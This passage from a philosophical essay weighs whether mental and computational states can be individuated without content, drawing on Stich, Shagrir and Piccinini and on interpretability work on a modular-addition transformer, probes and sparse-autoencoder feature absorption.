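Crane sees two other routes for Stich. Stich could copy explanations in terms of belief and desire and delete the contents, or he could ignore such explanations and build a theory from inputs, outputs and the states between them. Crane objects to the second route by describing a "train science" of a British railway network. Its primitives are engines and carriages, and a well-formed train is an engine with at least one carriage. Rules known as the timetable govern how trains interact, and a train counts as the 16.05 from Cambridge to Liverpool Street because it leaves and arrives at the right times, whatever it looks like. Crane thinks it absurd to call this system syntactic. If Stich defines his types in the same way, he has shown that the mind has a causal structure,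 but not that it has a syntax.

The example works less well against the idea that we can identify states by their roles. "The 16.05 from Cambridge" is a legitimate type, with different engines and carriages as its tokens on different days, and identifying it requires no semantic interpretation. Crane accepts that definitions of this kind need not be flawed, but he objects to calling them "syntactic". Stich could drop the word and keep the classification.

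Stich may not have to give it up, because he already has a test, which requires causal relations among states to mirror formal relations among formulas. When a state mapped to "if P then Q" combines with one mapped to P, the formula's structure determines the result, whatever P and Q are. On the railway, by contrast, the order of engine and carriages doesn't affect when a train leaves or where it goes. This difference does not involve meaning. But molecules may well pass the same test, since their structure determines how they react, so a theorist who relies on it should expect to classify some surprising things as syntactic.

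Crane also warns against inferring too much from our ability to describe Alf's states without mentioning what they mean. Many linguists study grammar independently of meaning, and none of them concludes that English has no meaning. In Crane's terms, such a description shows descriptive independence, whereas Stich needs conceptual independence, the possibility of syntax without any semantics. This is a fair point against anyone who thinks that leaving contents out of a theory shows that there are none. But someone who asks only what makes two states the same does not have to claim that they lack content.

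### Behaviour that content groups together

Crane objects that the first route, copying belief-desire explanations without the contents, still relies on content to classify the behaviour being explained. I can greet a friend by waving, saying "hi", punching him playfully on the arm or pretending to ignore him. These movements may have little in common physically, but Crane argues that they are all greetings because states with some of the same content cause them. A list of movements would not be enough, because the same punch can express irritation. A psychologist explaining why people greet their friends has therefore used content to group the behaviour before she proposes any inner states. Stich said in 1983 that nobody had promised psychology would be easy, and admitted that psychologists still had much work to do on a content-free vocabulary for behaviour.

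Stich recommended syntactic theories of mind because he thought they would capture generalisations that content-based theories miss. Egan (1989), in *What's Wrong with the Syntactic Theory of Mind*, argues that syntactic theories capture no psychological generalisations that content-based theories cannot, and that they appear unable to capture a large class of behavioural regularities that content-based theories readily explain.

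The argument is roughly that psychologists should explain regularities in what people do, and that some of these regularities, possibly including greetings, hold among actions that are alike only when we describe them by the contents of their causes. A theory that never mentions content has no single description for those actions or their causes, so it splits one regularity into unrelated facts. The argument concludes that psychologists have to use content to explain such regularities.

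This would establish dependence in selection. Crane accepts Fodor's view that there is no difference in content without some difference in form, and he concedes that if Stich could find the formal properties, he could state every generalisation that Fodor can. So each greeting has a cause with a syntactic type, and one could list those types without mentioning content. But nobody would choose just those types unless they knew that the states had something to do with greeting a friend. The dependence is stronger only for someone who insists that psychology must explain the fact that people greet their friends, described in those terms.

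Stich can reject that. He wrote that it was far from clear that cognitive psychologists should aim to explain speech as described in terms of meaning, and he could say the same about greetings. Crane points out that this gives up a lot, because a whole branch of linguistics is devoted to explaining what words and sentences mean. On Egan's other claim, Stich's best evidence is people such as Mrs T, whose states are hard to describe by content. Aydede replies that if a syntactic psychologist may write new generalisations for unusual minds, so may a psychologist who uses content, and that anthropologists regularly describe the beliefs of distant cultures. This seems right about distant cultures, whose beliefs are unfamiliar, but it is less convincing about Mrs T, because there may be no good answer to what she believes.

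### Where a syntactic theorist could begin

Even if a finished syntactic theory could stand on its own, somebody would have to construct it. Aydede argues that this is impossible without content:

1. In a syntactic theory, a term such as "the belief-like state mapped to P" refers to whatever state has the role that the whole theory describes.
2. Before the theory is nearly complete, such terms therefore refer to nothing.
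3. To work out the theory, a psychologist has to refer to the states whose causes and effects she is studying.
4. Her only other way of referring to them is by their contents.
5. So she has to use content to construct the theory.

Aydede's model for how psychologists actually proceed is the work of the philosopher Brian Loar. *Must beliefs be sentences?* (1982) defends a functional theory of belief that is consistent with sentences in the head but does not require them. It does require conceptual roles that we can ascribe to different people. Loar wanted to explain content in functional terms, not get rid of it, so he had no objection to using it at the start. As Aydede describes the procedure, Loar first picks out beliefs by the propositions believed, such as that it is raining, and states how these beliefs depend on observation, on one another and on action. He then replaces each proposition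 with a purely formal expression and defines each belief by its place in the resulting structure. At that stage the theory looks almost exactly like one of Stich's, except that Loar ties observational beliefs to things in the world, such as rain, rather than to stimulation at the surface of the body.

Crane offers an obvious reply on Stich's behalf, and Aydede anticipates it. Psychologists might use everyday talk of belief to find a theory that does not itself use such talk. Chemists first recognised acids by their sour taste, but a modern definition in terms of donating protons does not mention taste. On this view, the argument shows only that psychologists depend on content to discover the theory. It still counts against Stich's stronger claim that psychologists can and do develop theories of mental processes without attending to what the inner formulas mean.

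One of Aydede's two answers is that if content is as vague and parochial as Stich says, then the states a psychologist first picks out by content will have the same faults, so Stich is not entitled to use content even temporarily. But a rough tool can be good enough to start a theory, as taste was for the chemists, provided that the theorist can regroup the states as she learns more about their causes and effects.

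Aydede thinks it absurd to call a classification free of semantics if a theorist obtained it by means of content and then deleted the content. Such a classification, if it succeeded, would partly explain what content is. If the final types match the original contents exactly, Stich has shown what content consists in rather than replaced it, a result Loar would welcome. If they diverge, as Stich expects because of cases like Helen Keller's, content only helped the theorist find the types. The starting-point argument does not establish which will happen.

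### Naming states by their coordinates

Stich and Aydede were writing about human minds, whose inner states nobody could list. A trained network's states can be listed from the start. A researcher can refer to the value of coordinate 803 of the residual stream after layer 12, at the fifth input token, before she has any idea what it does. She can then intervene on it to build a causal theory of states she has already named. So the premise that we can refer to states only by their content until the theory is complete is false for networks.

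A neuroscientist could in principle name neurons by their positions, so the premise was open to doubt for brains too. Gualtiero Piccinini and Susan Schneider debated how to classify mental symbols in an online exchange, *On Individuating LOT Symbols* (LOT stands for "language of thought"). Schneider wanted to classify them by the laws that govern them, without mentioning meaning. Piccinini asked how anyone would discover those laws, which is close to Aydede's question. He suggested that symbols are components of a computing mechanism, or states of its components, so a scientist who works out the mechanism piece by piece can classify a symbol by its primitive computational role, the way it affects those components. Schneider agreed that this would work in principle if we knew the algorithms, but replied that neuroscience offered no clear way to individuate the states involved in central thought.

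We know the primitive operations of an artificial network, but they are too uniform to help much in classifying its states. The components that read the residual stream multiply each coordinate by weights and add up the products. In two networks of the same design, coordinate 803 has the same primitive role, although it may matter mostly for French grammar in one and for arithmetic in the other. Classifying states by what the components do to them gives us types that different networks share, but none as specific as a "Golden Gate Bridge" state.

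Coordinates therefore settle Aydede's question about where to begin, but not which sets of values belong together. Suppose a network's state has only two coordinates, and one component reads it with weights (3, 4). The states (5, 0) and (1, 3) both give this component the value 15. A second component reads the same coordinates with weights (1, −1), and gets 5 from the first state and −2 from the second. If we go by the first component, we have two tokens of one type, and if we go by both, we have two types. We know all the numbers, and they don't settle which classification to use. If we count every difference that affects any component, we will end up with nearly as many types as states. If we ignore some differences, we need a reason for ignoring those ones. The reason could be formal, such as a preference for types that make the causal theory short, or semantic, such as a difference having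 no bearing on whether the text is about a bridge.

Another of Aydede's objections also applies differently to the network. Following Fodor, he argued that almost any stimulus can make a well-informed person think of a horse, even a ripple in water where horses might be, so no scientific description covers all the stimuli that do. For the bridge direction in Claude 3 Sonnet, a simple description covers all the relevant inputs, namely those on which the model's activation, measured along that direction, exceeds a chosen threshold. A computer can apply this description to any text without using the concept of a bridge, but the description doesn't identify what those texts have in common.

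Loar's procedure closely parallels the case of the three-neuron cat direction. Once the researcher has the numbers, she can delete the word "cat", and they will pick out the same states whether she found them using cats or by accident. Aydede's second answer therefore fails for a direction defined by those numbers, since the classification no longer depends on how she arrived at it. But if she later found that the direction also responds to foxes and adjusted the numbers to exclude them, she would be treating the numbers as an attempt to capture the states that are about cats, and content would be part of the standard that the type has to meet.

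Within a single network, it is easy to say when a state recurs because its direction stays the same, so Aydede's worry about finding types that different people share does not arise. It does arise between separately trained networks, because coordinate 803 in one has no particular relation to coordinate 803 in the other. A researcher therefore has to match states by their roles. Even though she knows every weight, the roles will correspond only approximately, and the states for "gay" and "lesbian" could be as hard to tell apart across two models as across two people. Comparing whole mappings should help here too, and researchers can measure how often such methods recover the same units. But if two candidate matches fit almost equally well, and she chooses between them by checking which state responds to text about lesbians, she is using content to match the states.

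## Whether content settles which computation a device performs

An electronic gate might have two inputs and one output, each at either a high or a low voltage, with the output high only when both inputs are high. If high means 1 and low means 0, the gate computes AND, since it gives 1 only for two 1s. If high means 0 and low means 1, the same gate, physically unchanged, computes OR, since it gives 0 only for two 0s.

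Philosophers disagree about what determines which computation a physical device performs. According to the semantic view of computation, the answer depends partly on what the device's states represent. This view poses a problem for Stich's proposal to classify mental states by mapping them to formulas, because a critic can argue that the mapping itself depends partly on content. The view also bears on how researchers decide which values in a trained network to treat as the same.

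### A device that is two gates at once

Swapping 0 and 1 in the two-level gate changes only the names of its states. *The Nature of Physical Computation* (Shagrir 2022) describes a device for which we must also decide what the states are. Its inputs and outputs can be low (0–3 volts), middle (4–6 volts) or high (7–10 volts). The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and middle otherwise. To treat the device as a gate with two values, we have to group the middle level with either low or high.

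| Inputs, in either order | Output | Only high counts as 1 | Middle and high both count as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, middle | middle | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, low | middle | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| middle, middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| middle, low | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |

The three-level device is an AND gate if only high voltage counts as 1, and an OR gate if middle voltage counts as 1 too. Both readings assign 0 to the lower voltages and 1 to the higher ones, so the difference does not come from swapping the labels. Fresco, Artiga and Wolf (2024), in *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation*, call this ambiguity abstract because it concerns which physical states we group together. They call the two-level gate's ambiguity interpretative because it concerns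 the values we give to states.

Shagrir adds a second gate with the same three levels. Its output is high if exactly one input is high, low if both inputs are low, and middle otherwise. If only high counts as 1, this gate computes XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one input is 1. If middle also counts as 1, it computes OR. Suppose we feed the same inputs to both gates. If only high counts as 1, the pair is an adder. For example, when both inputs are high, the first gate's output is high and the second's is middle, which we read as 1 and 0, binary for two. If middle also counts as 1, we read the same outputs as 1 and 1, and the pair is two OR gates.

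Another of Shagrir's devices computes AND under both groupings. But when its inputs and output are all in the middle range, it is turning two 0s into a 0 under one grouping and two 1s into a 1 under the other. So people can agree about which function a device computes and still disagree about which state it is in.

Shagrir calls this simultaneous implementation. His claim is much weaker than the conclusion of the triviality arguments, that almost any object implements almost any program. Each of his groupings puts neighbouring voltages together and matches the device's actual causes and effects.

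### The master argument

Shagrir uses such devices in what he calls the master argument for the semantic view. Here, an automaton is an abstract machine, such as a network of logic gates, defined by its states and the rules for moving between them.

1. A physical device may implement several automata at the same time.
2. When we classify devices by what they compute, we may count one of these automata in one setting and another in a different setting.
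3. So something must determine which automaton counts in a given setting.
4. What determines it is, at least in part, the content of the device's states.
5. So the classification of devices by what they compute depends partly on content.

To support the second step, Shagrir imagines two people adding numbers, one with the pair of three-level gates and the other with a machine that can be read only as an adder. We would say that the two machines compute the same thing, but we would stop saying so if the first person later used the pair for a job that needs two OR gates. The third step follows because the voltages support both readings equally well.

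For the fourth step, suppose the original three-level gate is part of a system that sorts fruit. Its middle and high outputs both represent oranges, and its low output represents apples. Shagrir thinks the gate then computes OR, and that it would compute AND if the middle output represented apples instead.

The example need not be about fruit. If low and middle meant green and high meant red, changing the colours to apples and oranges would not change the computation. Content matters only because it determines which voltages mean the same thing. The argument therefore gives us no reason to treat AND and OR as different computations in the two-level gate, since high and low differ in content whichever of them means 1. Mark Sprevak, who also defends the semantic view, does use the two-level gate, and holds that we have to know which voltage represents 1 before we can say what the gate computes.

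Shagrir accepts that we can define each automaton, and establish that a device implements it, without mentioning content. So the fruit example alone supports only dependence in selection, since content picks out one of several automata that the device implements anyway. He reaches a constitutive conclusion by distinguishing between implementing an automaton and computing. On his account, being a certain kind of computing device consists partly in having states with certain contents. A critic can accept everything he says about voltages but deny that there is any further fact about which automaton is the device's computation. Shagrir himself comes close to this view in *In defense of the semantic view of computation* (2018), where he writes that the computation is "truly" indeterminate if there is no content in the internal states that would have to settle the choice between two automata.

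### Classifying the device by its own workings

Dewhurst (2016), in *Individuation without representation*, agrees that we cannot call the two-level gate AND or OR until someone assigns values to its voltages, but he argues that its table of voltages is enough to identify its computation. A mirror-image gate, whose output is low only when both inputs are low, has a different table. If we put 5 volts on one input and 0 on the other, the original gate outputs 0 volts and the mirror image outputs 5, so we can tell them apart without deciding which is the AND gate. Dewhurst likewise takes the three-level device's computation to be its whole table, with three kinds of state, and holds that AND and OR appear only after someone groups two of the three together.

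This answers both puzzles, but it makes it very hard for two devices to perform the same computation. Fresco (2021), in *Long-arm functional individuation of computation*, imagines a hydraulic gate that responds to water as the electronic one responds to voltage. On Dewhurst's view they perform different computations, and so do two AND gates in the same phone if their voltage ranges differ at all. Dewhurst admits that his argument, taken to its extreme, might imply that no two systems compute the same thing, and that he is unsure how best to respond. He suggests, among other things, letting the relevant experts decide which differences matter, as cardiovascular experts do when they compare two people's hearts. Shagrir replies that a physicist can ignore the difference between a wooden bar and a metal bar because the two share another physical property, such as temperature. If a device's only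 computational property is its complete table, the experts have no other computational property to compare.

Dimitri Coelho Mollo avoids the worst of this problem by identifying a computation by the pattern of the table, without the specific voltages. On his account, two voltages belong to the same class if the device as a whole responds to them in the same way. An electronic gate that works at 1–3 and 4–6 volts, another that works at 2–4 and 5–7 volts, and the hydraulic gate therefore all perform the same computation. The three-level device has three classes, and it computes a function on three values rather than AND or OR.

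However, on this account a three-level adder and a two-level adder can never be computationally equivalent. Shagrir finds that implausible. He imagines a factory whose sensors all work by implementing the same automaton. If engineers found that some of them also responded to an extra threshold, he thinks we would still call all the sensors equivalent. Coelho Mollo accepts the consequence, arguing that a device with more levels can do more.

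Coelho Mollo is probably right that we can classify a device without mentioning content if we count every difference it responds to. Shagrir is probably also right that scientists usually ignore some of those differences when they explain what a device does. For example, they explain how a brain circuit signals the position of the eyes by describing it as computing an integral, and they would keep that explanation if the circuit turned out to make finer distinctions. The dispute is then about whether anything other than content can determine which differences to ignore.

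### Looking beyond the device

Piccinini thinks a device's functional properties can settle which computation it performs. In *Computation without Representation* (2008), he argues that these properties, which do not include content, determine the kind of a computational state. We learn them from an explanation of the mechanism. He doesn't think the two-level gate is a problem for this view. In a later passage that Fresco, Artiga and Wolf quote, he writes that relabelling "does not alter how the system works or what it's capable of".

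For the three-level device, he would look at what it is connected to, as far out as the sense organs and muscles. Suppose the output drives a robot arm that moves only when the output is high. Low and middle then have the same effect, which is a reason to group them together, and the device computes AND. (Strictly, the arm gives us only the grouping, since calling movement 1 and stillness 0 is another choice of names.)

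Shagrir replies by imagining a more sensitive arm that stays still for low, moves moderately for middle and moves a long way for high. We then have to decide whether a moderate movement counts as movement, so the arm's behavior again leaves open which computation the device performs. Piccinini can answer that devices usually perform their maximal task, the one that uses every distinction they can make, which here is the function on three values. But Fresco, Artiga and Wolf point out that the part of a processor that does arithmetic usually has more inputs than it needs for any one operation, so in many contexts it is not performing its maximal task.

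Their own proposal is that which computation a device performs depends on what the device is for in its environment. They imagine a species of plankton with two light receptors. It drifts when neither receptor detects light, swims upwards when both detect bright light, and moves sideways in every other case. This is Shagrir's device with light as input and movement as output. When the plankton is looking for food near the surface, only swimming upwards helps, so moving sideways and drifting count as the same output and the system computes AND. When it is trying to get away from competitors of its own species, swimming upwards and moving sideways both help, so they count as the same output and the system computes OR. Natural selection could have favoured the system for both effects, and which computation it performs depends on which effect is relevant.

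Fresco and colleagues appeal to things like food and competitors only when the device and its immediate connections do not settle which computation it performs. In one version of the example, other parts of the plankton receive the system's output. One part has a threshold that groups sideways movement with drifting, while another's groups it with swimming upwards. If these thresholds are determinate, there is no need to mention food or competitors.

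Fresco argues in his earlier paper that whether a biological purpose counts as content depends on one's theory of representation. On liberal theories, an internal state that reliably guides an animal towards food represents food. Stricter theories require more, for example that the animal track the food through several independent cues, or perceive it as constant while the light and viewing angle change. A system can have a purpose without meeting such conditions, so on the stricter theories the appeal to purpose is not an appeal to content.

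Shagrir answers with a dilemma. If purposes and contents always select the same automaton, he says, then the purposes explain what content consists in, and the semantic view survives. If they sometimes select different ones, we may need content to explain what the system does. Suppose that middle and high outputs both represent oranges, but that the arm moves only for high. To explain how the system sorts apples from oranges, we have to say that it computes OR, because the AND reading does not explain the sorting.

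The first half of the dilemma works only if purposes amount to content, which the stricter theories deny. The second half seems right about explanation, but it does not establish the single computation that Shagrir needs. The OR reading explains the sorting and the AND reading explains the movement, and there is no obvious reason why only one of them must be the device's computational identity. Which reading we use depends on what we want to explain, so content is relevant when we want to explain something about content.

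### A network that adds modulo 113

The same questions arise about a small, closely studied network. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, where numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again, so that 60 + 70 is 17. The network received each number as a list of 113 entries, with a 1 in the position for that number and 0 everywhere else. This format contains no information about which numbers are larger than others or next to each other. The team trained the network on 30 per cent of all possible pairs. It soon memorised them, but it gave correct answers for the rest only after around 10,000 passes through the data, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking.

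Nanda and colleagues found that the network places each number on a circle, like an hour on a clock face. For a wave of frequency k, the number x goes at k·x/113 of a full turn from the start, and the network stores the position as the cosine and sine of that angle. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding two angles. For each candidate answer c, the network calculates

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

which is largest when c is the correct sum. A wrong answer can score almost as well on one circle, so the network adds up the scores from several. In the main network there were five, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

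The evidence was partly descriptive and partly causal. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a single frequency accounted for more than 85 per cent of the neuron's variation. Removing any of the five frequencies from the network's output sharply increased its errors, while removing everything except the five reduced the error measure by 70 per cent.

Whether the network has a state of the type "frequency 14" depends on how we name the numbers. Suppose we rename every number by doubling it modulo 113, so that 5 becomes 10 and 60 becomes 7. No two numbers get the same name, because 113 is odd. Every sum remains correct, because 2a + 2b ≡ 2(a + b) modulo 113. For instance, 60 + 70 = 17 becomes 7 + 27 = 34. Mathematicians call this kind of renaming an automorphism, which *Digital Finite Group Theory* (2026) characterises as a relabelling that leaves the code for the whole operation table unchanged.

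The frequencies do not keep their names. Let y be the new name of the number x, so that y ≡ 2x. Then 7y ≡ 14x modulo 113, and two angles that differ by whole turns have the same cosine, so

cos(2π · 14x/113) = cos(2π · 7y/113)

Doubling the names modulo 113 turns the wave of frequency 14 into a wave of frequency 7, although every weight and activation stays the same. For an odd frequency such as 35, the new frequency is the number whose double is 35 modulo 113, which is 74. A cosine wave of frequency 74 is the same as one of frequency 39, because 74 and 39 add up to 113. The five frequencies therefore become 7, 39, 36, 21 and 26. Multiplying the names by 14 instead of 2 would have turned the first frequency into 1.

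Everything that does not refer to the names stays the same. There are still five frequencies, and the 44 neurons that followed frequency 14 still follow a common wave. The connections and the damage from removing a wave are also unchanged. Relations between the frequencies survive too. For example, 42 is three times 14, and 21 is three times 7. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports that in two-layer networks trained on this kind of task, each neuron settles on one frequency, and the neurons are spread almost evenly over all the available ones. Training does not appear to favour any particular frequency, so the number 14 reflects an accident of training and a convention about names.

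### Whether choosing the names is interpretation

A researcher who had the network without names for its input and output positions could name them herself, provided she knew which output position went with which input position. She would run every pair of inputs and record the results. One position leaves every other unchanged when added to it, and she would call it 0. She could then call any other position 1, call the result of adding it to itself 2, and continue until all 113 had names. Any of the 112 choices for 1 gives a correct table of addition modulo 113. She would find the same waves whichever she chose, under different numbers. So finding and defining this structure don't depend on knowing what the positions stand for.

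Choosing names may still count as interpretation. Nanda and colleagues chose a certain position to stand for the number five, and anyone who calls it "5" is reporting what it represents. Fresco reports that Sprevak regards even the labels 0 and 1 on a gate as representational content. On that view, "frequency 14" is a partly semantic description, although we can replace it with a non-semantic one, such as "a wave and another with three times its frequency".

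The choice of names matters more when we ask whether the network adds. Suppose we rename each number x as 4^x modulo 227, which again gives 113 different names. The numbers 3, 5 and 8 become 64, 116 and 160, and 64 × 116 is 160 modulo 227. Every correct sum becomes a correct product, so the network that added now multiplies. In an online post about his paper, Piccinini distinguishes functions defined over the inputs and outputs themselves from functions defined over the objects they denote. The network computes one function over its positions, whatever we call them. Over numbers, it computes addition under one interpretation and multiplication under another, so content does settle which of the two it computes.

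In this respect the network is like the two-level gate, since the groupings stay the same and only the names change. We cannot turn the three-level device's AND reading into its OR reading by renaming, because the two readings put the middle voltage in different classes. The network has a similar problem, but it concerns how to describe the steps between input and output.

### Later reanalyses of the network

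Nanda and colleagues thought that the network combines the two angles by multiplying waves of a and b, which gives the angle of the sum directly. Other researchers called this method the Clock and contrasted it with the Pizza, in which the network adds the two points on the circle as vectors and computes with the resulting vector. They reported that small changes to the attention layer determined which method a network learned. If so, networks could use different computations to perform the same task perfectly.

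A later paper, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), casts doubt on the difference. For each neuron, the researchers renamed the numbers so that the neuron's frequency became 1. Neurons from Clock networks, Pizza networks and plain MLPs then looked alike. In the first layer, all of them were close to a wave in a plus a wave in b, without the products that Nanda's team had described. On this account, each frequency narrows the answer to a group of candidates that are close together on that frequency's circle, and combining the frequencies leaves one candidate. The number of frequencies that networks learn grows only with the logarithm of the modulus.

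Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, compared the shapes that groups of neurons trace out. For both kinds of network, two dimensions captured over 99 per cent of the variation in a group, and the shape was the flat disc expected of a Pizza. They concluded that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice". A November 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues still presents the trigonometric account as the algorithm that analysis recovers from such networks.

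Others have changed the picture in smaller ways:

- *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) found that the wave a neuron passes to the output is shifted by almost exactly twice as much as the wave it receives.
- *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes the frequencies in two-layer networks as taking a majority vote, with the training penalty on large weights pruning those that are not needed.
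- *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) found input weights closer to square waves than to smooth ones. Idealised networks built from the timing of these waves reached 95.8 per cent accuracy, even though the trained networks they came from scored 0.40 per cent.
- *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that a different learning rule makes a network depend on more frequencies, so the number of frequencies survives renaming but is not fixed by the task.

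Throughout these disagreements, everyone knew what the inputs and outputs stood for. This could not settle whether the network multiplies waves or adds them, so researchers argued from how well each formula fitted the activations and from the shapes the activations formed. Shagrir allows that the contents of inputs and outputs are sometimes not enough, and that we then need the contents of the internal states. But the researchers' only reason for saying that a group of neurons represents the angle of the sum, rather than two angles added as points, was that the activations seemed to fit one formula better than the other. In this case, they had to settle the computation before they could assign the content.

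## What a feature is and where meaning enters the search for one

The network that adds modulo 113 has a single task, so the researchers who analyzed it knew roughly what its internal states had to do. A language model has far too many tasks for that. Researchers who study language models usually look for units they call features, and whether they must interpret a feature to find it depends partly on how they define the term.

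### Definitions with and without content

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions of a feature and found fault with all of them. If a feature is any function of the input, then "cat plus car" and "cat minus car" are features just as much as "cat" and "car", although they look more like mixtures of features. If a feature is a property that humans can understand, the definition leaves out too much, since AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein shapes, might rely on a chemical structure that no chemist yet understands. Elhage and colleagues tentatively settled on the third definition, a property of the input that a sufficiently large network will reliably dedicate a neuron to representing, though they admitted that it is slightly circular.

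Only one of these definitions requires that people understand the feature. A function of the input can be just a list that pairs each text with a number. Under the large-network definition, the behaviour of networks determines which properties count, but a feature is still identified by the property that a neuron represents. A feature in this sense therefore has content by definition, even if nobody can put that content into words.

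Later definitions differ more widely. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that interpretability researchers apply the word "feature" to neurons, directions, the units of a sparse autoencoder and the nodes of a circuit. All of these are things a researcher can intervene on. The paper itself defines a feature purely geometrically, as a subspace of the representation space, such as a line or plane through the origin. Whether a feature means anything is, on this definition, a separate question that needs its own evidence.

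Barez and colleagues, by contrast, use "feature" for any representation that corresponds to a human-interpretable concept. They formally define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space whose activation predicts the presence of a concept and is causally relevant to it. Under this definition, a direction that corresponded to no concept would not be a feature, however much it affected the model's output.

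They also allow that a concept may have no natural human description, as long as it is a reusable unit of information recognisable in different contexts. This makes the definition harder to apply. If nobody can say what a concept is, the only evidence that it has occurred twice is that the network was in states with similar causes and effects both times. Sorting states by concept would then give the same groups as sorting them by causal role, and it is unclear what content adds.

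Some definitions combine the two approaches. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, describe features as interpretable properties that neurons encode, and formally define them as directions in activation space. A direction that nobody can interpret meets the formal definition but not the first.

Williams and colleagues complain that the word covers both vehicle and content, and the complaint applies to "feature". Iwan Williams had made it at greater length in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* (2024), with examples from well-known papers. Chris Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that weights connect features, which puts features inside the network. But they also wrote that some neurons recognise "dog related features, including heads", where the features are parts of the dog. Elhage and colleagues mostly use the word for properties of the input, such as the colour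 red, but they also call curve detectors, which are neurons, a feature.

This ambiguity could easily settle by accident whether identifying a feature presupposes interpreting it. If a feature is a property, such as being a curve, then identifying one means saying what something is about. But if a feature is a neuron or a direction, it is far from obvious that identifying it requires knowing what it is about. An argument that switches from one meaning to the other will seem to have proved more than it has.

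One remedy is to use separate terms. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, call the learned units of a sparse autoencoder "latents" and keep "feature" for an idealised human concept, which a latent may or may not capture. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, distinguish a feature, a pattern in the data, from its feature vector, the direction that encodes it.

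### Starting from a concept

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property of the input from a network's activations. It usually computes w·a + b, where a is the activation vector. Training adjusts w and b until the result is high for inputs that have the property and low for the others. The trained w is a direction in activation space. Chanin and colleagues, for example, trained probes to recognise the first letter of a word from the activations of Gemma-2-2B, a language model from Google. They prompted the model for each word's first letter, recorded its activations at that word, and kept a fifth of the words for testing.

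Concept vectors often take less work to find. For instance, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "woman" gives a candidate gender direction. The three-neuron cat direction is another example.

In all these cases the researcher needs the concept before she can begin. She uses it to choose the examples, and a probe's training objective also compares every prediction with a label. These methods therefore depend on content to find features.

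The labels also determine which direction the researcher finds, because a probe finds the best-fitting direction for whatever labels she supplies, whether or not the rest of the network uses that distinction. Suppose a probe can predict from one layer's activations whether a model will refuse a request. According to Joshi and colleagues, this establishes that refusal can be decoded from the layer, but not that the model represents refusal there. To show that the direction matters, the researcher would have to change the activations along it and see whether the model's behaviour changed.

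A probe also cannot find a unit that nobody thought to label. Barez and colleagues make a similar point about concept bottleneck models, which are networks that must reach their answers through a fixed list of human concepts. They contrast this semantic constraint with structural ones, such as sparsity, which allow researchers to discover features they had not specified. They suggest that discovery methods may be more useful for safety, where the worry is often about unforeseen failures.

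### Starting from activations

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. Its encoder turns an activation vector a into a list f of latent activations, and its decoder turns f back into an approximation of a:

f = ReLU(W_enc a + b_enc)

â = W_dec f + b_dec

Training adjusts the two matrices and the constants to reduce

loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + …)

The squared term measures how far the approximation is from the original. The L1 penalty after it adds up the activations of all the latents, and λ sets its weight. Each column of W_dec is a direction, and â is essentially a sum of these directions in the amounts that f specifies. Developers usually keep each direction at length one, since otherwise the autoencoder could reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the activations smaller.

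No term in this loss depends on what an input is about, but the loss can still favour "cat" and "car" over their mixtures. Suppose that a network represents cats and cars by two directions at right angles. If the autoencoder has a latent for each, a picture of just a cat incurs a penalty of 1. If its latents are "cat plus car" and "cat minus car" instead, the same picture activates both at a strength of about 0.71, for a penalty of 1.41. As long as cats and cars seldom appear together, sparsity favours the units that seemed natural to Elhage and colleagues, for a purely statistical reason.

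The result depends on which things occur together, though, and those groupings need not match our concepts. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes sparsity as a proxy for interpretability and lists several ways it fails. If two things often appear together, training may produce a latent for the combination. An autoencoder with many latents may split a broad category such as punctuation into commas, full stops and question marks, and keep no latent for punctuation in general, even if the general category is what affects the model's behaviour.

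Splitting is not always a defect. In one of the autoencoders that Google DeepMind published for Gemma, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for words that begin with a lowercase "l" and another for those that begin with a capital "L". They thought the pair might be more useful for some purposes and a single latent for others. Williams and colleagues go further and argue that splitting looks like an anomaly only if one assumes that the network has one true decomposition.

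### How sparsity can cut across concepts

The case is harder when one concept implies another. Suppose a model represents "starts with L" and "is the word lion" as perpendicular directions of length one. Ignoring everything else the model represents, the activation at the word "lamp" contains one unit of the L direction. At "lion" it contains one unit of each direction, so its length is √2, or about 1.41.

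If the autoencoder learned one latent for each direction, as one would expect, both would be active at "lion" with strength 1, and the penalty would be 2. A single latent that points along the diagonal between the two directions can rebuild "lion" by itself with strength 1.41, which lowers the penalty to 1.41. The L latent must then be inactive at "lion", which is possible if its encoder subtracts the lion direction from the L direction. Its activation is then 1 − 0 = 1 at "lamp" and 1 − 1 = 0 at "lion".

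| Word | Penalty with one latent per concept | Penalty with a merged "lion" latent |
|---|---|---|
| lamp | 1 | 1 |
| lion | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1.41 |
| 95 words like "lamp" and 5 occurrences of "lion" | 105 | about 102 |

Both versions rebuild every activation perfectly, so only the penalty distinguishes them. It is lower for the version with one latent for "starts with L, except lion" and another for "lion, including its L". Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption.

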